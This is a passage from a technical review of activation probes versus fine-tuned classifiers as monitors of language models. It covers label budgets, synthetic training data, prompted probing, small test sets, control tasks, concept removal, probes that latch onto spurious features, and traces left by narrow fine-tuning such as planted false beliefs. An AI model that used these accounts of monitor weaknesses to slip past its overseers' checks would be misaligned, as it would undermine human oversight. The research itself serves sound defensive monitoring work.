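Freezing a model's weights might reduce performance less in a larger model, if larger models already compute more of what the task requires. Testing this takes at least four classifiers, a probe and a fine-tuned version of both a small model and a large one. McKenzie and colleagues have all of these except the fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, so their results can't show whether it is true. The same-model results of Cunningham and colleagues include a fully fine-tuned large model, but not probes on the smaller ones.

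All four classifiers should train on the same labels, including any examples from the deployment. The comparison can include a guard model if it is first fine-tuned on those labels. The test sets should include both familiar and shifted data, with the same shift for every classifier. Otherwise, a classifier may score higher because its training data covers more of the test cases, and the gain could be mistaken for an advantage of its method.

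The part that turns activations into a score should match too. If the probe pools tokens with self-attention and the fine-tuned model has only a linear head on its last token, the comparison also varies the pooling. Each method needs several seeds and a comparable hyperparameter search. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset, which they say would be prohibitive for a guard model with billions of parameters. Researchers could report results both for an equal number of trials, which is fairer to fine-tuning, and for an equal training budget, which reflects the probe's practical advantage of needing less compute per trial.

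An operator may reasonably want a different comparison, one that holds running cost equal and lets model size vary. The probe should then be compared with the best classifier that fits the same budget per message, at the false positive rate the operator can tolerate.

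## How much labelled data each method needs

Most of the classifiers compared so far learned from thousands of labelled examples. Developers fine-tuned the widely used open guard models on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples, according to Alderete and colleagues. An operator who wants to detect a new kind of misuse may have thirty examples, or as few as three, and the best method may be the one that learns most from them.

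A probe often needs fewer than a hundred labelled examples, even though it fits thousands of parameters. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine how many labels a method needs, so the fact that fine-tuning adjusts millions or billions of parameters doesn't show that it needs far more labels than a probe.

### Why parameter counts mislead

If a probe starts from w = 0 and trains on 20 texts, each training step adds some multiple of each text's activation to w. The final w is therefore a weighted sum of the 20 activations, determined by 20 numbers however wide the residual stream is. Similarly, while the kernel approximation holds, Tomihari and Sato's formula for the change in a text's score has one term per training text, even when fine-tuning changes billions of weights.

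How well 20 labels work depends on whether the model represents a new dangerous request similarly to the dangerous requests in the training set. Pretraining largely determines this similarity for both methods.

When both methods train on the same labels, the one with fewer parameters doesn't consistently do better. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compares probes with full fine-tuning at detecting harmful behaviour by AI agents. A probe that reads several layers and has under a thousandth of the trainable weights scored 2.0 points above full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B and came within half a point of it on Llama-3.1-8B. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) reports the opposite result on satellite images. When the researchers cut the training data to 30%, fine-tuned models kept more of their performance than linear probes. One fine-tuned model's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) fell from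 0.579 to 0.525.

A tiny classifier can also perform badly when trained on too few labels. *CHAIR* (2025) trained a seven-parameter classifier to detect false answers, using 50 random training sets of each size. With only a few questions, many of the classifiers scored well below the baseline because their training questions happened to fit a rule that didn't generalize. It took about 15 questions to improve on the baseline consistently.

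### A few positives and many negatives

When a kind of misbehaviour is rare, a probe has few positive examples to learn from but plenty of negative ones, which show ordinary behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether to train a probe on all the available negatives or only as many as there are positives. They trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives, and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

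The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes, compared with a balanced training set. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
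| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

A simpler probe than theirs shows why the gain is limited. Let w be the average positive activation minus the average negative one. If single activations vary with variance σ² along some coordinate, the error in w along that coordinate has variance

σ² × (1 / number of positives + 1 / number of negatives)

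With five positives and five negatives, the variance is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.2006σ², about the same as with ten of each. Even unlimited negatives can only halve the variance, which matters little once there are enough positives to make the error small.

In the last two rows of the table, the probes were trained on emails and tested on text messages, and the extra negatives lowered recall. Perhaps 1,750 harmless emails teach a probe what harmless *emails* look like, which doesn't help with a different format.

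Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam in the style of the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the positives to ten or twenty times the original number made performance worse, probably because the probes learned GPT-4o mini's style. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical.

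Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so these results are probably better than they would be for subtler misbehaviour. Choosing the five best probes by their AUROC also inflates the results, since an operator with only three positives could not choose them this way. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not fine-tune any models, so a fine-tuned model might have done just as well with the same few positives.

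They found that larger models usually needed fewer positives, with some exceptions. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) supports this with far more data, from 20 models in five families and training sets of 32 to a million labels. Probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, falls towards a floor as labels increase. Larger models have a lower floor, and their error falls faster. A probe on a large chatbot may therefore need fewer labels than one on a small model.

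### Coverage sets the amount of synthetic data

Operators with no real examples can ask a language model to write some. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many examples a probe needs for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from a prompt that described each kind of conversation in the tests. Linear probes on Gemma-3-27B were trained on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws per size. The tests covered 14 kinds of conversation, including four of the collections McKenzie and colleagues used for high-stakes messages.

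AUROC averaged over the test sets and the four generating models was:

| Training conversations | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.804 | 0.639 | 0.587 |
| 30 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.636 |
| 80 | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.706 |
| 170 | 0.930 | 0.885 | 0.749 |
| 590 | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.840 |

Checkervarty summarizes each learning curve by fitting

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

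where L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, k sets its steepness, and m is the number of examples that brings half the gain. The median m was 22 for the first two concepts and 164 for instruction-following. If k is 1, a set of 80 examples brings 78% of the gain when m is 22, but only 33% when m is 164.

Instruction-following has a higher m than the other two concepts mainly because its different kinds of example substitute poorly for one another. When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on the same kind of conversation, the difference between concepts nearly disappeared, with a median m of about 11 for instruction-following and 7 for the other two. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds. For instruction-following it was 0.80, since learning to spot a needless refusal does little to help a probe detect replies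 that contradict a document. Coverage of the different kinds accounted for 79% of the gap in m on synthetic data and 66% on real data.

This gives operators a way to estimate their needs before seeing any real traffic. They list the K kinds of conversation that the concept covers, generate some of each, and measure T, the average AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The estimate is

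examples for half the gain ≈ (7 to 17) × [1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)]

The bracket is 1 when T is 1, where examples of any kind will do, and K when T is 0.5 (chance), where every kind needs its own examples. For instruction-following, with K = 6, real examples gave T = 0.59 and a bracket of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. Synthetic examples gave a bracket of 3, while the measured value was about 5. Checkervarty treats the estimate as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

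The small totals exclude a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations used to decide when to stop training each probe. These conversations came from the same sources as the tests, and an operator with only 80 synthetic conversations wouldn't have them. Probes trained on data from the test sources reached about 0.98 on all three concepts, and adding more synthetic examples of the same kind didn't bring the synthetic-trained probes up to that level. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' finding that as few as 32 real examples from the deployment improved their probes.

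Fine-tuning presumably needs the same coverage, since the distortion theory predicts that it makes errors in directions missing from the training data, but Checkervarty tested only probes.

### Asking the question first

Adding a question to the prompt can reduce the number of labels a probe needs. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. After each passage, they asked the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to a question such as whether the passage contained violence. They then trained a linear probe on the last token's activation, just before the model would answer. They call this method prompted probing, and it resembles the appended question that Cunningham and colleagues used in their cost study. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions,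 and negative film reviews.

Prompted probes had a higher AUROC than probes on the passage alone, and the advantage was largest with few labels. With enough labels, every kind of probe could beat the model's own yes-or-no answer, most clearly on false answers. Adding labelled examples to the prompt instead didn't help, and on harassment and violence it tended to make the model's answers worse.

Tillman and Mossing's explanation is that the question makes the model gather information about the concept at the last token. Without a question, that token's activation reflects whatever helps predict the next word, such as topic, language and tone, and the probe needs labels to distinguish violence from these other features. With the question, the next word depends on whether the passage is violent, so the activations for violent and non-violent passages should already be far apart.

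The question might instead bring out knowledge that the passage's own activations lack. Tillman and Mossing doubt that this matters much, because a method that uses only those activations did about as well when given plenty of labels. That method trains a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. For each feature, the probe receives the highest value across the passage's tokens. The method adds no text at test time, but training the autoencoder required over 140 billion tokens.

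Prompted probing gives up some of the probe's price advantage. Take a passage of 1,000 tokens, ten concepts and a 30-token question for each:

| Arrangement | Extra tokens the large model must process |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probes | 0 |
| Questions after the original text, sharing one reading of it | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| Questions after a reformatted copy of the text | 1,000 + 300 = 1,300 |
| Each concept also named before the text | more than 10 × 1,030 = 10,300 |

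Naming the concept before the passage takes the most computation, because a different opening changes every later activation and the model has to reread the passage for each concept. This order helped only slightly, so Tillman and Mossing mostly put the question at the end. They also reformatted each conversation as plain text, which means the model has to read the whole conversation one more time.

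On a 70-billion-parameter model, a 30-token question takes about 4 trillion operations. An 8-billion-parameter classifier needs about 16 trillion to read the whole passage. Four separate questions therefore take about as many operations as the classifier, even without reformatting, and a single classifier could be fine-tuned to output all the labels at once.

Tillman and Mossing didn't fine-tune GPT-4o for comparison, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. This anecdotal evidence suggests that the added question gives no advantage over fine-tuning when labels are plentiful.

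Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a forerunner of this idea in *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing*, and they did include fine-tuning. They used GPT-J, an early open language model, and turned a review such as "very interesting." into "Review: very interesting. Sentiment:" before probing it. In a second version, they also put one labelled example of each class in front. The table gives average accuracy over 11 tasks for the same kind of linear classifier.

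| Method | 4 labels per class | 8 labels per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the plain text | 54.0 | 59.4 | 81.3 |
| Probe with template | 59.5 | 64.6 | 84.3 |
| Probe with template and examples | 69.1 | 70.3 | 84.6 |
| Examples in the prompt, no probe | 63.2 | 63.9 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | – | – | 87.9 |

With four labels per class, the template and examples added 15 points to the plain probe. With all the labels, they added 3 points, which halved the gap to full fine-tuning. On one sentiment task, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 84.9% depending on which two example reviews came first, and the worst pair included a mislabelled one. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned only on the full datasets, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would also have done better with four labels per class.

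### Learning curves of fine-tuned classifiers

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) traced such curves for fine-tuning in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They compared two fine-tuned models with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option in a list without training on the task. The table shows how many labels each fine-tuned model needed before its macro-F1 was clearly higher than Jev's. The two models are DeBERTa-v3-large, an older text encoder, and Qwen3.5-4B, a language model that they trained with LoRA on training sets of only three sizes (100, 500 and 2,500 labels).

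| Task | Classes | DeBERTa, fully fine-tuned | Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| General assistant requests | 150 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely |

Qwen needed fewer labels because its prompt listed the options in words and it could already do the tasks fairly well before training. As with prompted probing, the wording of the task gave the model information that it would otherwise have had to learn from labels. With a hundred labels on the 150-class task, DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev, while Qwen scored less than 3 points below it.

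*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reports similar results on tasks from 24 published papers. With 500 training labels, a Qwen model trained with LoRA closed 97% of the gap between prompted Jev and the papers' own methods, which used the full training sets. A fine-tuned encoder closed 59%. An automated search for better questions to ask Jev closed 72% without changing any weights. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with ten examples per category beat prompted GPT-4 by over 5% on two tasks but did not help with sentiment.

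These budgets also exclude the labels used for validation. Iqbal and colleagues chose settings and when to stop training using a full validation set, which had 1,921 examples for hate speech. When they instead set aside a fifth of each budget for validation, DeBERTa's macro-F1 on financial sentiment at 100 labels fell from 64.3 to 51.0.

These curves aren't directly comparable with Checkervarty's, because one set shows macro-F1 over three classes with human labels and the other shows AUROC over two classes with synthetic training data. Together they support only a rough estimate that, for concepts with two or three classes, about a hundred labels can be enough for either method to be useful, provided that the labels cover the cases and the model already represents the concept well. None of these studies traces both methods' curves on one model with the same labels, so they don't show which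 method performs better with a hundred labels.

### Test sets too small to rank classifiers

Comparing classifiers also requires labelled data. Suppose a classifier flags two of the 200 harmless messages in a test set. Its measured false positive rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%, or about 1,200 to 36,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

| False alarms | Harmless test messages | 95% interval for the true rate |
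|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.9% to 1.1% |

Among classifiers with a true false-positive rate of 1%, about one in seven will flag none of the 200 harmless messages and look perfect, and about one in seven will flag four or more, which is at least double the true rate. Comparing recall at a 1% false-positive rate has the same problem, because each classifier's threshold then depends on its two or three highest-scoring harmless messages.

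Several of the studies above have test sets of about this size. Tillman and Mossing had 373 negatives for harassment and 300 for violence. One of Checkervarty's high-stakes test sets has 86 conversations, half of them negative, so a single false alarm raises the false positive rate by 2.3 percentage points. Both studies report AUROC, which is less noisy because it uses the whole ranking, but with 43 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.96 is still uncertain by about 0.04 either way. In *Train After You Measure* (2026), which fine-tunes models on one person's email, some of the leads amount to fewer than three messages.

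More negatives are easy to get. If one message in 10,000 is dangerous, an operator can treat 20,000 ordinary messages as harmless without labelling any of them. About two will be dangerous, which hardly matters when there are nearly 200 false alarms. Measuring recall still requires labelled positives. If a classifier catches 25 of 50, its true recall could be anywhere from 36% to 64%, so another classifier that catches 30 isn't clearly better. For a concept like high-stakes messages, real positives beyond the first hundred or so may be more useful in the test set than in training, since Checkervarty's probes gained only 0.016 in AUROC between 80 and 590 examples.

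## What a successful probe shows about the model

Accuracy may be enough for choosing between classifiers, but it doesn't settle what the monitored model itself represents. A successful probe may support any of three claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The concept is decodable from the activations | A probe labels new texts better than the best guess made without the activations |
| The model represents the concept | Neither the probe's own learning nor features that merely accompany the concept can explain the probe's accuracy |
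| The model uses the representation | Altering the representation changes the model's behaviour, and does so more than an equally large random alteration |

Suppose every dangerous request in a dataset contains the word "explosives" and no harmless one does. A probe could then label the requests perfectly even if the model represented the word but not danger. A model that does represent danger may still answer every request the same way if its training didn't make its answers depend on danger. The accuracy figures in the earlier comparisons show only that concepts can be decoded.

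### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. They then created a control task with the same words and tags, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it might always be a preposition.

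ELMo can't have learned these random tags during its training. A probe can get them right only by recognizing each word from its activation and memorizing the tag that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and they report these results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
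| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words from the same activations. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and removed much of the memorization. Dropout, which randomly blanks out some inputs during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

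The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The neural network often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually tagged such names correctly. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural network detected "proper noun" and "ends in s" separately and combined them into a label that ELMo's representations didn't encode.

A model trained on records of Othello games shows the same problem. In early attempts, non-linear probes could recover the board from the model's activations when the labels were black, white and empty, but linear probes could not. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda then found that linear probes work if the labels are instead the current player's piece, the opponent's piece and empty. If the current player's piece is 1 and the opponent's is −1, and black to move is 1 and white to move is −1, then a piece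 is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is 1, as in the earlier example of "good" and "not good". The non-linear probes could compute the colour from features that the model does represent, so their success is weaker evidence that the model represents colour.

The same caution applies to the more elaborate probes for harmful prompts, such as Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe and Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention probe. These may serve an operator better than a linear probe, but their extra accuracy is weaker evidence of what the monitored model had computed on its own.

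A linear probe can also miss information that a model has, so its failure is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Hewitt and Liang's second real task was to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. After they tuned all the probes for selectivity, the best neural-network probe still scored 92.8, against 91.0 for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. Some of ELMo's information about sentence structure is probably in a form that a linear rule can't read.

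### Objections to control tasks

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as on the probe. If the activations identify each word clearly, any reasonable probe will do well on the control task. This happened in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probe that works through a prompt reached 74.5% accuracy on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

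Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline but object to how Hewitt and Liang build theirs. Control tags, unlike real tags, never depend on context, so the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. This task does not resemble language and may be much easier than the real one.

An alternative is to measure how hard the labels are for a probe to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations. In one version of this measure, the probe trains on a growing share of the data and predicts each new batch of labels before training on it. A label to which the probe assigned probability 0.9 takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, while a label guessed blindly from 45 equally likely tags takes 5.5 bits. Random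 tags take many bits because the probe has to train on each word before it can predict the tag. On this view, the number of labels a probe needs is evidence about the model. A concept that a probe learns from 20 examples is easier to extract from the activations than one that takes 2,000. *Pareto Probing* (2020) likewise recommends reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, since researchers can easily game either one alone.

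Control tasks need adapting when a concept belongs to a whole text. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will help that run reach the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well using only the position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks every other connection between states and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen-2.5-7B. For dangerous requests, a researcher could similarly shuffle labels within each topic or data source. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels is almost as accurate as the original, the original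 was mostly recognizing topics or sources.

### What accuracy by layer adds

Comparing layers can help to separate what the model computes from what was already in the words. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear probe on both of ELMo's recurrent layers, and on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors:

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
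| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is 96.6% accurate, which is lower than on the first layer and barely higher than on a network that has learned nothing about context. But this result is better evidence than the first layer's that ELMo has computed the part of speech. The control column shows that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has less chance to memorize words.

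For concepts like danger, the useful baseline is a probe on the word embeddings, before any layer has processed the text. Such a probe already separated Ermellino and colleagues' education prompts well, so those prompts can't show much about later layers. A large rise in accuracy from the embeddings to a middle layer is better evidence, because it means the layers in between made the concept easier for a linear rule to read. A fall in later layers is ambiguous, because the model may have dropped the information or moved it into a form the probe can't use.

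### Concepts that a model encodes without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed models for a concept that could not help with the task they were trained on. They trained sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained about 70,000 pairs of sentences, all in the past tense, so telling past from present was no use for the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally many ordinary pairs.

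A probe for tense did about as well after past-tense training as after ordinary training. On encoders that average the states of a recurrent network, it scored 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The scores were high mostly because the encoders had started from pretrained word vectors, which already carried information about tense. With random word vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

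An artificial task showed that a probe can detect information that is useless for the model's task. Encoders read pairs of strings made of the letters a and b and judged whether both strings began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had a c inserted at a random position after the first letter. The c had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders kept less of this irrelevant information.

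These percentages come from recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, so we can't assume they hold for a chatbot. But the general problem is probably worse for large language models. Almost any property of a text can help predict some later word, so a base model may encode danger, tense and topic for reasons unrelated to how it answers a dangerous request.

### Removing a concept and watching the behaviour

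To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can take the concept out of the activations and see what changes. If a probe has found the direction w, the simplest removal is a projection:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) × w

In the earlier toy example, the probe had w = (1, −0.5, 2) and the activation for "explosives" was h = (1, 0, 1.5). Since w·h = 4 and w·w = 5.25, the projection gives h′ = (0.24, 0.38, −0.02), and w·h′ is zero apart from rounding. After the projection, this probe gives every token the same score.

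A new probe may still find the concept along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the procedure, training a new linear probe after each projection, until a probe does no better than always giving the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

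| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

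Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property in BERT and how much removing that property damages BERT's predictions, though six properties are too few to say much about the general relationship. A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Part of speech can also be decoded, and removing it did far more damage than removing random directions.

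The grammatical relations in the first row are a weak case because taking out 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, and the random control does almost as badly. Elazar and colleagues also gave the damaged model the correct label and retrained its output layer. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, this restored word accuracy to 92.7%, which suggests the removal took out little that the label couldn't replace. For grammatical relations, it restored accuracy to only 73.8%.

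The answer also depends on the behaviour a researcher measures. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers masked that word, removing information about where phrases start and where they end lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than the random control did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

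To test whether a chatbot uses its representation of danger, a researcher could remove the direction the probe found and count how many dangerous requests the chatbot still refuses. The researcher could then compare the change with the effect of removing random directions. The chatbot should also perform as well as before on unrelated tasks. Otherwise, a drop in refusals could be a side effect of general damage.

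### Probes that pick up a neighbouring feature

Removal tests rely on the probe having found the right direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can find the wrong one even when the activations contain a perfect feature for the concept. This happens if another feature coincidentally matches the label on the hardest training examples.

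In this invented example, one coordinate of the activation measures danger and another measures how much the text is about chemistry. The last two columns give each text's distance from the boundary between the classes, which is positive on the dangerous side.

| Training text | Danger | Chemistry | Probe on danger alone | Probe with w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly dangerous, chemistry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.79 |
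| Mildly harmless, other topic | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1.79 |
| Blatantly dangerous, other topic | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1.79 |
| Plainly harmless, chemistry | −3 | 2 | −3 | −1.79 |

Both probes label all four texts correctly, and the training data include counterexamples to the link between chemistry and danger. But every text is at least 1.79 from the second probe's boundary, while two are within 1 of the first's. When a linear rule can separate the classes, cross-entropy training without a penalty on the weights moves towards the rule with the widest gap, given enough time. Here that rule is the second probe, w = (2, 1). It gives a harmless question with a lot of chemistry, at (−1, 3), a score of 2 × (−1) + 3 = 1 and flags it. The high-stakes probe that reacted to the word "emergency" may have failed in the same way.

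Removing the wrong direction can then make it look as if the model uses a concept that it doesn't use. For a text at (3, 1), projecting out (2, 1) subtracts 1.4 × (2, 1) and leaves (0.2, −0.4), which changes the sign of the chemistry coordinate. If the model's behaviour depended only on chemistry, the behaviour would change, and a researcher who thought they had removed danger would wrongly conclude that the model was using danger.

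Kumar, Tan and Sharma reproduced this failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers on texts in which a given concept always had the same value, so the classifiers could not be using it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". They then removed the concept with Elazar and colleagues' procedure. This classifier ended up guessing at random whenever the concept and the task label were correlated in the data used for the removal, but not when they were uncorrelated. Another classifier, trained on a simpler artificial dataset, ended up guessing at random even without a correlation. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem, because at some intermediate steps this second classifier relied on the concept more than it had at the start.

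The proof assumes that separate coordinates hold the concept and the other features, which is unusually favourable for a probe. Real activations are probably messier, so a probe can go wrong in more ways. Ravichander and colleagues argue that if suppressing a concept doesn't reduce a model's performance, the model doesn't need the concept, but that a drop in performance has several possible causes. By that reasoning, Elazar and colleagues' finding on phrase boundaries is stronger than their findings on parts of speech.

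A researcher can check a probe by testing it where the usual correlation breaks. In the example, these are dangerous texts about other topics and harmless texts about chemistry. Kumar, Tan and Sharma's spuriousness score compares the probe's accuracy on such texts with that of a clean probe, which they train on data where the other feature never varies:

spuriousness = |1 − probe's accuracy / clean probe's accuracy|

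A probe that gets 60% of the mismatched texts right when a clean probe gets 90% has a score of 0.33. Training data in which the features vary independently is better still. McKenzie and colleagues partly achieve this with pairs of situations that share a topic but differ in their stakes. These pairs should help a fine-tuned classifier as much as a probe.

### Why a fine-tuned classifier's accuracy does not answer these questions

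The head of a fine-tuned classifier is a linear probe on the last layer, and the classifier's output depends on what the head reads. A successful classifier therefore represents its label and uses that representation. This doesn't show that the model represented the label before fine-tuning, since the training may have created the representation. For example, Velasco and Roque's network learned its tasks from random weights, so it represented nothing at the start.

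Researchers can learn more by probing a model before and after fine-tuning. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) did this with three text encoders, fine-tuning each one either to judge whether sentences are grammatical or to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. One of their linear probes detected sentences with two neighbouring words swapped. The table shows how many points this probe's accuracy changed, averaged over the upper half of the layers.

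| Model | Grammar training, first token | Grammar training, mean of tokens | Review training, first token | Review training, mean of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Training on grammar made word order much easier to decode from the first token, which these classifiers read, but only slightly easier to decode from the average over all tokens. Even after this training, decoding from the first token was not significantly better than decoding from the average over the original model's tokens. Much of the information that training seemed to add was probably in the original activations already, and fine-tuning gathered it at the first token. Training on reviews made word order harder to decode with either kind of pooling. Changes in the lower layers were mostly small.

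*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) divides a model's activations for a given task into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and the regions spanned by different clusters don't overlap. The fewer the clusters, the simpler the rule that can separate the labels. On a task with 50 types of question, a BERT with 4.4 million parameters needed 399 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after it, and the accuracy of a small neural-network probe rose from 68.1% to 84.0%. The 110-million-parameter version went from 162 clusters to 51, and its probe gained only 5 points because the original activations already supported a better classifier.

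Fine-tuning also made the model's representations of the training and test data less alike. For part-of-speech tags in a slightly larger BERT, the correlation between label distances in the two sets fell from 0.96 to 0.72. On a task about the functions of prepositions, it fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and the probe's accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 85.1%. This was the only case in which fine-tuning lowered accuracy, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the theory that fine-tuning adjusts features more for the training examples than for others. Zhou and Srikumar found that the clusters mostly kept their relative positions, so fine-tuning adjusted an existing arrangement more than it created a new one.

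The same design would work for a danger classifier today. If a probe on the base model does nearly as well as a probe on the fine-tuned copy at the same layer, the base model probably already represented most of what the copy uses. If only the probe on the copy succeeds, fine-tuning either created the representation or made it linearly readable, and a more expressive probe with a control task could help to determine which. Removing a direction from the fine-tuned copy would test whether its classifications depend on that direction. Neither experiment on the copy would show that the deployed model uses the concept when it answers users.

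### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can leave marks on activations even for texts that have nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers had fine-tuned, or that they had fine-tuned themselves, for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two residual streams at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer:

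difference = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

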